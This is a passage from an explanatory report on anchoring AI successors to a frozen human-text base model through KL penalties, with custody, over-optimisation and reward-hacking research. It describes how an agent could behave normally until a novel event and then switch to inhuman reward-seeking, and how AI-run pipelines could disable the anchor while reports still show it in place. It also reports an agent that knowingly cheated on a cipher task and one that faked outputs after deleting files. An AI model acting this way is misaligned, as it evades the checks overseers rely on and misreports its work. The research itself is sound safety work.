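A second remedy is to train a new and larger model on old text. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, so a developer could use today's methods and computing power to train an anchor on crawls that predate ChatGPT. Researchers already train models with dated cutoffs for other reasons, mostly to keep information about the future out of forecasting models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists several of them. TiMaGPT is a set of twelve small English models with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. ChronoGPT has one version for each year from 1999 to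 2024, and Ranke-4B covers cutoffs from 1913 to 1946.

The largest of these projects shows how far back a developer can reasonably go. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on 54 billion tokens of historical English. The model handles language reasonably well, but its corpus is about 400 times smaller than *K2-Horizon*'s. They had to filter the corpus heavily by date and guard against modern knowledge leaking in during post-training. An anchor would avoid the second problem because it has no post-training. A 1913 model's training data contains no AI text, but the model would anchor its successors to the opinions of people who could get into print before 1913. A cutoff in late 2022 keeps the corpus almost entirely human and still fairly modern. Training a small anchor takes a moderate amount of computing. Each of Tice's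 6.9-billion-parameter models took about 20,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.

To include newer text, the developer would have to separate human writing from AI writing. In Graphite's tests, three detectors missed between 0% and 4.9% of articles written entirely by AI. If AI writes half of new articles and the filter misses 5% of those, about 5% of the text that passes is still AI-written. That is a lot, given that Tice's team changed its model's choices with an addition of 1%. Graphite did not test AI drafts that a person had edited, which are probably harder to catch. Detection is also much weaker in some languages, and one detector that Visokay and colleagues tried caught only 15% of AI text in languages other than English. Dolezal and colleagues suggest recording human authorship with cryptographic signatures when people publish, but this would not help identify human text already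 published since 2022.

The third remedy is to replace the anchor on a schedule, say every five years. If the replacement is a recent model from the same line, the reference inherits that line's drift, so total drift has no limit. A lighter version would update the old anchor with a small amount of new human text. Even that carries a risk, because Tice's late additions permanently changed the model's dispositions while making up only about half of the last 1% of training. A developer who updates an anchor should therefore test it against the original on questions about conduct, and keep the original for the next comparison.

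Of these, a large model trained on text from before late 2022 looks like the best default. It is stronger than any model from that period, needs no detector, and inherits nothing from the models it constrains. When it becomes too weak, the developer can train a bigger one on the same archive, though the new network's architecture and training method could change its dispositions somewhat.

### Who keeps the weights

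Someone has to store the anchor, decide when to replace it and make sure training uses it. The developer has a reason to weaken the anchor whenever it slows down a product. If AI systems run the training pipeline, they load the anchor's file and write the code that applies the penalty. If those systems are faulty or prefer looser limits, they could remove the safeguard while every report still shows it in place.

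Publication solves part of the problem. The K2 Team released 380 tagged checkpoints from its six models, along with the training data and code, so anyone can keep a copy and use it as a reference. The final weights of the largest model take up 758 gigabytes and fit on one ordinary disk. A company may not want to publish a base model, because the model hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests and because competitors could use it. It could instead deposit copies with two or three outside bodies, such as a national library and a government testing institute, and require all of them to agree to any replacement.

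The developer publishes a cryptographic hash of the anchor when freezing it, so that outsiders can detect a swapped file. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one digit of the file changes. Whoever controls an online account can move a checkpoint's label to another file, but can't make a different file match the fingerprint. Converting the anchor to a new tokeniser or number format also changes the fingerprint, so an outside custodian should repeat each conversion from the original and compare the results.

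Even if the anchor file is correct, the penalty may not be, because the training code could load the anchor and then ignore it, or exempt the prompts where it matters most. As a stronger check, the custodian could rescore a random sample of the successor's training outputs on its own machines, with its own copy of the anchor. If the pipeline had altered the penalty on 1% of outputs, a sample of 300 would include at least one of them 95% of the time. People have to choose the sample outside the pipeline, from the full record of training, so that the system being inspected doesn't select the evidence.

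This check would miss an anchor that differs from the original on only a few rare inputs. The fingerprint covers that case, so a custodian would need both.

### The case for curated text

There is a serious argument for replacing human training text with synthetic text. Most web pages are poor training material, and examples of expert work become scarce as models approach expert level. Synthetic text can be cleaner and can cover situations that people seldom write about. It also gives the developer control over everything a model learns. The developer can leave out dangerous knowledge, so that no jailbreak (a prompt that gets round safety training) can bring it back. It can illustrate the values it wants in many situations, test how the model generalises, and revise the text. It can also describe a slightly altered world with planted opportunities to misbehave, then test whether the model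 takes them. On this view, a model would see real human writing only briefly, at the end of training, if at all.

Recent evidence supports the part about teaching values. In Tice's experiment, curated documents reduced bad choices far more than filtering did. *It's All Training* reports that a 600-million-parameter model pretrained on web text gave no valid answers before post-training. After post-training, it still scored more than ten points lower than the same model trained on the synthetic corpus. The evidence that omission helps is weaker. The filtered model, whose training data contained little about AI of any kind, made the bad choice more than three times as often as the model trained on text about AI systems rejecting bad options. A model that has never seen misconduct may be unable to recognise and avoid it.

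The larger difficulty is that models write the synthetic text. A developer controls the instructions, but the model chooses the words, and earlier experiments showed that a model's traits can pass to another model through text that seems unrelated to those traits. The synthetic part of the K2 corpus is ten trillion tokens, or roughly 7.5 trillion words, and a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 250,000 working years to read it once. Developers would therefore have to rely on models to audit the text, and in a line of AI-built successors those could be the same models that wrote it.

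Curation also means the same people choose the values, the training text and the tests, so a mistake in their idea of good conduct could affect all three and go undetected. Human text contains many mistakes, but they come from millions of people who were not working from one plan. Developers do choose which human text to keep, so the difference is one of degree.

A developer could combine the two approaches by training each new model on curated text and keeping a human-text anchor out of the training objective, using it only to measure how far the curated values have moved since the first generation. In Tice's experiment, that comparison would have shown a large change when the curated documents improved the model's choices. People would still have to read the answers to decide whether the change was an improvement.

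## What staying close to the base model rules out

Under a KL limit, the trained model can never perform an act to which the reference gives zero probability, however large the reward. Under a total variation limit of 2 percentage points, it can perform such an act 2% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only acts that become more likely are those that maximise the reward, even if the reference copies trustworthy people perfectly. Moving a percentage point of probability uses the same amount of the limit whichever act receives it, so the optimiser moves it to the act with the highest reward.

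The KL penalty for making an act more likely depends on how unlikely the act was to begin with. The table gives the penalty for an increase of 2 percentage points.

| Probability under the reference | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.002 |
| One in a million | 0.18 |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1.7 |
| Zero | Infinite |

A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behaviour certain if the reference produces it in one output out of 22,000, because ln 22,000 is about 10. The penalty on a behaviour is therefore as strong as the reference's prediction that people would not do it. But a base model gives almost every act some probability, even acts that the people it imitates would never perform.

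### Why an imitator leaves room for inhuman acts

Cohen and colleagues start from the premise that a careful imitator should be uncertain in situations its data don't cover. Someone who has watched a teacher for a year still can't be sure how she would act in an earthquake. An imitator in that position should spread its probability over many acts, including some that the teacher would never perform, because it lacks the evidence to rule them out.

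The formal version of this imitator is a Bayesian predictor. It starts with a list of hypotheses about how people behave and gives simpler ones more weight. It then adjusts the weights according to how well each hypothesis predicts the data, and uses them to average the predictions. In a new situation, past data can't distinguish between hypotheses that have agreed so far, so simpler ones keep more weight, including the very simple hypothesis "say nothing from now on".

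An optimiser can exploit this. Suppose a base model gives nearly all its weight to the hypothesis that a teacher stays silent in 1% of her replies, and a weight of 1 in 16,384 to the hypothesis that she has gone silent permanently. Training then rewards silence. The first silent reply adds a penalty of 4.6 nats, but it is also evidence of permanent silence, so the second adds 4.1, the third 1.0, the fourth 0.02, and later ones almost nothing. The total penalty for permanent silence is 9.7 nats, the natural logarithm of 16,384. If the base model had been certain of the 1% rate, each silent reply would have added 4.6 nats, for a total of 460 after a hundred replies.

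This becomes dangerous because policies that earn nearly the maximum reward tend to be simple. A short program can describe them by specifying a search for the acts that score best, though finding those acts may be very hard. When the reward is only a proxy, policies close to the maximum are also the most likely to be bad. Because these policies are simple, an imitator keeps a usable amount of probability on the behaviour that the penalty is supposed to prevent.

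### The theorem

Cohen and colleagues make this precise with Solomonoff induction, an idealised Bayesian predictor whose hypotheses include every computable way of behaving. A hypothesis that takes a program of n bits gets a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ. Let K(·) be the length in bits of the shortest program that describes something. Let ξ be the imitator, U the reward function, h the history so far, and E an event that has never happened before and happens now. Their Theorem 1 says that for any value v below the best achievable, there is a policy π that earns more than v and satisfies

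KL(π ‖ ξ) < d + K(U) + K(E) + K(v·ξ(h))

with the divergence in bits (one bit is 0.69 nats) and added up over everything the agent does from then on. The constant d covers the code for a search, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The last term is the cost of writing down the target value, scaled by the probability that the imitator gave to the history. In words, once something simple and unprecedented has happened, an agent can pursue almost the maximum reward for a fixed total cost, whatever the people it imitates would have done.

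The proof builds a rival for every hypothesis about how people behave. The rival makes the same predictions until E happens and then follows the reward-maximising policy. Its program is longer only by the terms on the right of the formula, Δ bits in all, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original. Data from before E cannot change this ratio, because both make the same predictions. When E happens, the rivals therefore hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight. The imitator then gives the reward-maximiser's acts at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-maximiser itself gives them, which limits the divergence to Δ bits.

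This is also why more human data does little to help. The amount of data from trusted people doesn't appear in the bound, because those data come from before E and fit both hypotheses equally well. More data can only raise K(E), by including more of the simple events so that the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. Proposition 2 in the same paper shows that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly over time than any computable function that tends to infinity. One such event is the clock reaching a particular number. Some enormous numbers, such as ten to the power of ten billion, take only a few symbols to write, so there is always a simple one ahead. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving car developers, who keep meeting road conditions that their huge datasets don't contain.

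The theorem gives an upper limit on the divergence the switch requires, so a tight enough limit on total divergence could still block it. Suppose the four terms add up to 1,000 bits, or 693 nats. A lifetime limit of 20 nats might stop such a policy, although the theorem doesn't prove that it would. A per-token penalty would not stop it, because 693 nats spread over a million tokens is less than 0.001 nats per token. If the switch adds 0.01 reward per token, it gains 10,000 in total, while the total penalty would be only 3,465 even with a β of 5, which held flattery to 12% in the poem example.

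An agent can also imitate people until the event arrives and save its whole budget for afterwards. Tests that developers run before the event would then find nothing unusual.

### A teacher that falls silent

To test whether something like this happens in practice, Cohen and colleagues used RL to train a language model to play a teacher in a written conversation. The open base model Mixtral-8x7B served as the reference and wrote the student's replies. A separate model scored each reply's sentiment from 0 to 1, and that score was the teacher's reward. In ordinary conversations, students often reply positively to good teaching, but maximising positive replies is a poor goal for a teacher.

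The usual fixed penalty per token didn't work. Once the teacher found a high-scoring strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. The experimenters therefore built a hard limit into the network, which could use at most 10 or 20 nats over a 256-token episode. At each step it chose how much of the remaining allowance to use.

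With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to give empty replies. The student then did the same, and an empty reply counts as neutral and scores 0.5. Empty exchanges take up very few tokens, so many fit in an episode, and the teacher even switched from double to single line spacing to fit more. It used most of its budget on the first few replies, after which the base model itself predicted empty ones. With 10 nats, the teacher didn't have enough budget to change the spacing or make every reply empty, but it used almost all of it moving in that direction and partly succeeded.

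GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Better transcript | More complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

Cohen and colleagues ran only three trainings with 20 nats and four with 10. They discarded one of the four because its teacher earned much less reward than the others, so their results describe what happens when the optimisation succeeds.

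They also argue that the teacher had moved further from people than from the base model. A divergence of 10 nats corresponds to a behaviour that appears in about one in 22,000 conversations. They think it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student who writes "I didn't want to bother you". This is a guess about human text, not a measurement, but it seems reasonable.

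Developers usually report and tune the divergence per token, but the experiment shows why the total matters more. Doubling the episode to 512 tokens with the same total budget halved the divergence per token, yet the teacher gave empty replies about as often as before with 10 nats and more often with 20. Switching to a new behaviour uses up divergence only once, and the behaviour can then continue for the rest of a longer conversation. For agents that work for days, an anchor that allowed an average of 0.01 nats per token would allow a total of 10,000 nats over a million tokens.

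### How far the result carries

The most obvious objection is that a Solomonoff inductor is uncomputable, so no real system is one. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that appears there should worry people who build increasingly careful learners. Their experiment doesn't settle this. Silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximising the reward, so the premise that high-reward policies are simple remains untested, as they acknowledge. A more ordinary mechanism could also explain why the switch incurred such a small penalty. Documents often repeat themselves, and a base model learns to continue whatever pattern it has just seen. A repeated behaviour would therefore incur little penalty after a few instances, even without any general preference for short programs. The practical problem for an anchor would be the same, but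 it would apply mainly to repetitive behaviour and much less to elaborate schemes.

The failure was also mild, because a silent teacher is unhelpful and perhaps condescending but not catastrophic. The optimiser was weak too, as training adjusted only one layer on top of Mixtral's internal activations. That weakness limits what the result proves, but it gives little reassurance, since a stronger optimiser should be better at finding easy ways to get high reward.

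In an online discussion of Cohen and colleagues' paper, one reader compared the result to adversarial examples, which are images altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier fail. In both cases an optimiser maximises a function while staying within a small distance of something normal. Image classifiers become more robust when they combine several resolutions, so the reader suggested checking that a model's output looks normal at several scales, from single tokens to a summary of the whole conversation. A summary such as "the teacher said nothing for an hour" would look strange even though each silent reply looked ordinary. The suggestion is untested, and it would work only if a base model gives such summaries a low probability, which still has to be shown.

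Another reader objected that the method works only until someone wants an AI to do something people can't. Cohen and colleagues accept that any such penalty could limit superhuman ability.

### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy changes the reference instead of the measure of distance. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already designed a pessimistic imitator in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Like the Bayesian one, it weights hypotheses about how people behave. It then ranks them by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. It gives each act the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis assigns to it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks a person what to do.

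Suppose three hypotheses remain about how someone would respond to the mediocre poem:

| Hypothesis | Frank | Flattering | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | 0% |
| B | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| C | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| Pessimistic imitator | 80% | 5% | 0% |

The imitator is frank 80% of the time, flatters 5% of the time and asks for help 15% of the time. It never stays silent, although silence is possible under hypothesis B. An averaging imitator would give silence some probability, which an optimiser could amplify.

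The guarantee assumes that the trusted people's true behaviour is among the hypotheses. If α is smaller than δ times the starting weight of that true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ the imitator never discards it. In that case, the imitator's probability for any act is never higher than the people's own, so a model's KL divergence from the pessimistic imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the people. A developer who keeps a successor within 10 nats of the imitator therefore also keeps it within 10 nats of the people, and the successor still cannot do anything they would never do. Cohen and colleagues summarise the change as moving from "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

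Requests for help become rarer over time. The cubes of the probability of asking, summed over all time, have a finite total, so the probability can't stay above 10% forever, because each step above 10% would add at least 0.001 to the sum. In a toy example, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants for three fussy clients of a travel agency, with about half a million hypotheses about their tastes. Over 32,768 time steps, it asked the human agent about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations. No client left in any of 20 runs.

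Nobody knows how to build a practical version of the scheme at the scale of a language model, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it as a reference for RL. An ensemble of base models that uses the lowest probability any member assigns to each token might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse one where a catastrophe is possible, because all its members could overlook the same possibility. Base models trained on much the same web text probably would. The scheme also requires people who can answer questions. A line of successors that does most of its work without them would either stop often or need someone to define what happens when nobody replies.

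### Over-optimisation under a KL penalty

The theorem offers one explanation for something that researchers had already measured. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a gold reward model in place of human raters, as Wolf and colleagues later did. The gold model had 6 billion parameters and the proxies had 3 million to 3 billion. As the language model moved away from its starting point, its gold score rose at first and later fell, while its proxy score kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under RL followed

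d · (α − β · ln d)

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the penalty weight). The score peaks where ln d equals α/β − 1, so if α were three times β, the peak would come at about 55 nats. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, and more preference data also reduced the problem.

Gao and colleagues' finding about the KL penalty is less encouraging for an anchor. The gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whatever the strength of the penalty. A stronger penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run early would, without improving the changes made up to that point. They warn that the result could be sensitive to their training settings. They also note that a very small, well-targeted change could alter behaviour substantially with little KL divergence, as the silent teacher later demonstrated.

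*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for DPO and similar methods. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), RL against an ordinary proxy did much better with a KL penalty than without one, as one would expect if the unpenalised run had gone past the peak. When the reward model was trained to give low scores where it was unsure, the penalty became unnecessary, and the penalty even excluded some good policies far from the reference. Pessimism can apparently go into the reward as well as the reference, and developers can already build pessimistic reward models.

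*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) describes a test in which a model could cheat a flawed grader. Without any penalty, it did so in up to half of its answers. A stronger KL penalty suppressed the cheating mainly by preventing change of any kind, so the model's accuracy stayed within 3 points of the untrained model's.

How large a budget is safe depends on how much is known about the true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the true gain from optimisation is at most

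σ · √( 2 · min{ K, ln(1 + 2pM) } )

where K is now the KL budget in nats, M the number of human comparisons behind the proxy, σ the spread of true reward among possible answers, and p the chance that any given answer is relevant to a prompt. Beyond the point where K equals the logarithm, extra budget can't bring a larger gain, and it leaves more room to exploit errors in the proxy. Even with p at 1, a thousand comparisons support a budget of 7.6 nats and a million support 14.5. A thousand times more data therefore less than doubles the useful budget and raises the possible gain by 38%. The proof assumes that true rewards follow a normal distribution. In experiments with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, the predicted form fitted the results closely, with R² between 97% and 99%.

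By this formula, a budget of 14.5 nats per output is reasonable for a developer with a million comparisons, yet a budget of 10 to 20 nats was enough to make a teacher go silent. The two set-ups differ in many ways, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that one cap on total divergence may not be able to allow the useful changes while preventing the simple harmful ones.

### Rewards with extreme errors

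The penalty can also fail when the reward is occasionally wrong by a huge amount. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the proxy reward as the true value plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, then for any target reward and any positive KL limit, some policy reaches the target within the limit. That policy may be no more useful than the reference model.

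Suppose the chance that an output's proxy reward exceeds t is 1/t³ under the reference model, for t of at least 1, so that the average reward is 1.5. Outputs that score above a million then occur once in 10¹⁸ outputs. A new model that produces them once in 100,000 outputs raises its average reward by about 15, while its KL divergence from the reference is only 0.0003 nats. If rewards followed a normal distribution with variance 1, the same divergence would raise the average by only 0.024.

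Such a model would look almost identical to the reference in any ordinary test. But in a billion outputs it would produce about 10,000 of the extreme ones, while the reference would almost certainly produce none. An anchor that bounds the average divergence can therefore miss rare but very important behaviour, which would occur regularly in a large deployment.

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper bound, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit. This can fail without independence. In one of their examples, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality but noisy only for mediocre answers. Selecting the highest scores then selects mediocre answers with lucky scores, and the true value ends up no better than average.

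Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for random text and for text from a chat model both looked mostly light-tailed. A search found strings with unusually high rewards, but a model that used the best one 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the reference and gain less than 0.03 in reward. Today's reward models therefore probably don't have heavy tails, though the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. If so, something else made the gold scores fall in Gao's experiments, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the proxies' errors depend on the true value.

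Later work also focuses on tails. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. Which one occurs depends on the tail of the gap between the measure and the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that this gap is independent of the goal. They find that dependence doesn't change the kind of effect when tails are light, and that a heavy-tailed gap can still produce over-optimisation. The light-tailed result is hard to reconcile with Kwa's example of noisy mediocre answers, perhaps because the two papers define the effect differently.

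The simplest protection against extreme rewards is to bound them, for example between 0 and 1. This works for many tasks but distorts some. A capped reward would give a share-trading agent no incentive to pursue gains or avoid losses beyond the cap, and profits are heavy-tailed. Heavy-tailed rewards could become more common as successors take on more work that pays off in money or other open-ended quantities.

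### What this means for an ageing anchor

None of this work concerns successive generations, so what follows is inference. An anchor trained on text from before late 2022 has no conversations from 2035 in its training data, and nothing in that data contradicts the hypothesis that people write normally until 2030 and behave quite differently afterwards. "The date is after 2030" is a very simple event, and for a successor working in 2035 it has already happened. If real base models resemble the idealised imitator at all, the successor should be able to switch to a simple, inhuman behaviour in a 2035 conversation with less divergence from the anchor than in one from 2021. The same applies to long transcripts of software agents writing to each other, which hardly existed in the anchor's training data.

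An old anchor also penalises correct answers about recent events, so a developer who wants a useful model has to allow more total divergence from the anchor. The successor can use the extra divergence for anything, including a switch of this kind, so an old anchor could constrain its conduct too little.

Replacing the anchor with the latest model would not solve this, because if that model had already switched, its successor could continue the behaviour without penalty. A new base model trained on recent human text would make recent situations familiar again, but by Proposition 2, another simple event absent from its training data would soon occur.

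Researchers could test the inference with a small experiment. They could put similar base models with different cutoff years in the same conversation, vary the dates and tools, and measure how many nats it takes to make a simple behaviour such as silence permanent. If that number falls as the situation moves further past a model's cutoff, an anchor's budget would have to shrink as the anchor ages, while the successor needs more of it for legitimate change.

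## What the anchor costs in capability

A KL penalty makes it harder for successors to learn any behaviour that is rare under the anchor, whether good or bad. If a developer loosens the penalty enough for successors to learn a skill the anchor almost never shows, they can also learn any bad behaviour that is equally rare under the anchor and earns the same reward. The rarer the skill, the more the developer has to loosen the penalty.

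### The price of a rare answer

In training on mathematics and code, the reward is often 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, works out the reward-tilted solution for this case. If the reference answers correctly with probability p, the best model under a penalty of weight β answers correctly with probability

p · e^(1/β) / (1 − p + p · e^(1/β))

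With β at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/β), or about 22,000. If the anchor answers correctly 1% of the time, the trained model does so 99.55% of the time, so the penalty barely reduces its accuracy. If the anchor answers correctly one time in a billion, the trained model reaches only 0.002%, or one correct answer in about 45,000 tries. Raising that to 99% requires lowering β to just under 0.04.

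The model's accuracy rises abruptly as β falls, from 1.7% at 0.06 to 33% at 0.05 and 98.6% at 0.04. A developer who lowers β gradually will therefore see almost none of the ability until a small further reduction brings out nearly all of it.

The same formula applies to faults. A behaviour with probability p under the anchor makes up more than half of the successor's outputs once its reward advantage over the alternatives exceeds β · ln((1 − p)/p). The table gives this threshold for two values of β.

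| Probability under the anchor | β = 0.1 | β = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| One in a million | 1.38 | 0.55 |
| One in a billion | 2.07 | 0.83 |

With the weaker penalty, a fault that is as rare as the new skill and earns the same reward also reaches 98.6%. More common faults need much less reward. In the poem example, 10% of the anchor's responses are flattering, so a reward model that scores flattery 0.09 too high would raise that share to half in the successor. With β at 5, the error would have to be about 11 to have the same effect. A developer who weakens the penalty to allow rare skills therefore loses most of the protection against ordinary faults, unless the penalty applies only to some prompts.

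A single value of β also can't suit every task. Dymetman calculates that for a model to be right 90% of the time, β should be about 0.23 if the reference is right 10% of the time and 0.45 if it is right half the time. He suggests that developers estimate the reference's accuracy from a batch of samples, then compute the β that gives the accuracy they want. That works for moderately hard problems, but if the reference is right once in a billion tries, the batch will contain no correct answers and the estimate will fail.

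If the anchor answers correctly with probability p, a perfectly accurate model must diverge from it by a total of at least −ln p. That is 4.6 nats if the anchor is right 1% of the time and 20.7 nats if it is right once in a billion tries. The perfectly accurate model with the smallest divergence, which Dymetman calls the filtered model, is the anchor with every wrong answer removed and the correct ones kept in their original proportions. This is an attractive target for an anchored successor, because the successor would solve problems in the ways people do and use each way about as often as they do.

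RL can't reinforce an answer that the model never produces. In TMax, the terminal-agent recipe from Lambert's group, the model failed all 32 attempts on roughly 40% of the tasks, so it learned nothing from them. Models therefore acquire rare abilities in stages, by learning easier problems first. Producing the one-in-a-billion answer every time still requires a divergence of 20.7 nats from a fixed anchor, whichever route training took.

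### The loss of variety under a weak penalty

In theory, lowering β towards zero leads to the filtered model, but Dymetman argues that real networks tend not to reach it. A network can easily memorise one correct answer, but spreading probability over all the correct answers in the reference's proportions is much harder, and some architectures can't do it. When β is small, a slight gain in accuracy outweighs a large loss of closeness to the reference, so training favours memorised answers.

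He demonstrates this with a tiny model that writes three-token sequences from a vocabulary of three. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as in 9 of the 27 possible sequences. The reference writes a correct sequence about 35% of the time. The trained model can look back only one token, so it can't compare the last token with the first. With β at 0.5, its outputs still covered about 19 sequences. At 0.2, 97% of its outputs were the three sequences that repeat one token, and at 0.1, 97% were a single sequence.

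The short memory doesn't fully explain the collapse, because other models with the same memory came much closer to the filtered model when he trained them towards it directly. A model with enough memory to represent the filtered model also collapsed at small values of β. He describes the conclusion as a qualitative prediction, and a 27-sequence world is far simpler than a language model's. But he connects it to a pattern that several groups have reported in models trained on verifiable rewards, which answer more questions correctly on the first try but, given many tries, sometimes solve fewer than the base model.

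If large models behave like this, a β low enough to allow a very rare skill may also be low enough for the model to lose most of the human variety the anchor was meant to preserve. The KL would only partly reflect this loss, because narrowing a set of correct answers to one that had a tenth of the set's probability adds just 2.3 nats.

### Developers who train without a penalty

Many developers of reasoning models and agents have removed the KL penalty. In *DAPO* (2025), researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University trained a base model, Qwen2.5-32B, to reason at length about mathematics. Its accuracy on AIME, a competition for strong school mathematicians, rose from near zero to 50%. They dropped the penalty because a model can move far from its starting point while it learns long reasoning, so they considered the penalty unnecessary. This explains why the penalty would hinder learning,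 but it doesn't show that the movement is harmless. Their ablations test five other techniques, adding one at a time, but do not test removing the penalty.

A rough calculation supports the worry that the anchor limits capability. In this recipe a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −1, so the most a model can gain by changing is 2. With β at 0.1, a divergence of 20 nats over the whole answer would cancel that gain. For the longest answers, at 20,480 tokens, the average divergence would have to stay below about 0.001 nats per token. A base model could exceed that just by adopting a habit of checking its own work.

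*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) lists GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3 among the models trained without the penalty and Kimi K2 among those trained with it. Lambert's lecture lists Kimi K2, along with GLM-5 and Kimi K3, as trained without it. Both could be right if Kimi's developers penalise departure from a recent version of the model and Lambert doesn't count that as a reference model.

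*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) used no penalty and raised a 9-billion-parameter model's score from 20.5% to 29.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where an agent carries out tasks by typing commands. The paper does not measure the trade-off between collapses and reward that Lambert described, but it reports that runs often collapsed after 300 steps. The team stabilised them by using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, making 32 attempts per task instead of 8, and improving the software that ran the agents' commands. Reducing noise from that software could by itself allow a run that would have collapsed at 300 steps to train smoothly to 1,000.

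These repairs improved stability, as a penalty might have, but they don't tie the model to any earlier behaviour. In a light check of the trained model's work, Ivison and colleagues found two clear cases of cheating. In one, the agent read a cipher's key from the cipher's own code instead of breaking it, called this cheating in its reasoning, and submitted the result anyway. In the other, it accidentally deleted the documents it was meant to process, created placeholder files with the same names, and wrote the results by hand. Both attempts scored zero. The paper describes no matching check of the model before training or of a model trained with a penalty, so it is unclear whether an anchor would have helped.

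*Terminal-RSI* (2026) studies terminal agents that improve themselves recursively, which is the situation an anchor is meant for. It also trains its agents without a KL term, although an appendix derives the reward-tilted solution of the KL-penalised objective.

Most recipes without a KL penalty still limit how fast a model can change by using clipping, which compares the model with the version that generated the current batch of samples. In *DAPO*, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it is 28% higher than in that version. The next batch comes from a newer version, so the limit moves along with the model. At 28% per batch, a token with a probability of one in a billion could reach 1% in about 65 batches. Over a long run, clipping therefore does little to keep the model close to the original base model.

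### Evidence that the penalty helps

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), NVIDIA researchers kept a small KL penalty while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model for far longer than usual on maths, code, science questions and logic puzzles. They report that the penalty stabilised learning and prevented entropy collapse, in which a model commits early to a narrow set of outputs and stops exploring. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes outputs more random, only delayed the collapse.

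They also think the disagreement with *DAPO* arises because the arguments for dropping the penalty apply mostly to base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas their starting model could already write coherent reasoning. A penalty may therefore be tolerable when the reference model already writes in the manner that training is trying to improve, but an original base model doesn't, and it will become a less suitable anchor as successors' ways of working change.

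Ackermann and colleagues provide the clearest comparison of runs with and without the penalty. They trained two small Qwen models on school maths problems with two sources of reward. One was a program that checked the final answer, and the other was a language model that saw the correct answer and scored each response from 1 to 5. Both rewards included points for formatting. The table shows accuracy on test problems.

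| Reward | Model size | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Program | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| Judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| Judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

When the program gave the reward, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by eight points and made almost no difference to the larger one. When the judge gave the reward, the larger model ended far below its starting point without a penalty. Models raised the judge's scores by adding brackets and invented formatting tags, while their true accuracy fell. The penalty therefore helps most when the reward is easy to exploit. No program can check whether an answer is honest or considerate, so rewards for such qualities resemble the judge more than the program.

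The comparison is limited because the researchers did not tune β for these experiments, ran the larger model only once per setting, and used a reference model already trained as an assistant, not a base model.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested gradient regularisation, which did better than either column in every row. It penalises the size of the training gradient, which steers the model away from sharp peaks in the reward, where a small change in the output produces a large change in score. It raised accuracy to 56.2% and 75.7% with the program and to 41.0% and 67.8% with the judge. They propose it as a replacement for the KL penalty, but warn that it could favour a broad region where the reward is wrong. It may be the better tool for a developer worried only about exploited rewards. However, it doesn't use any earlier model as a reference, so it does nothing to stop successive models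 from drifting.

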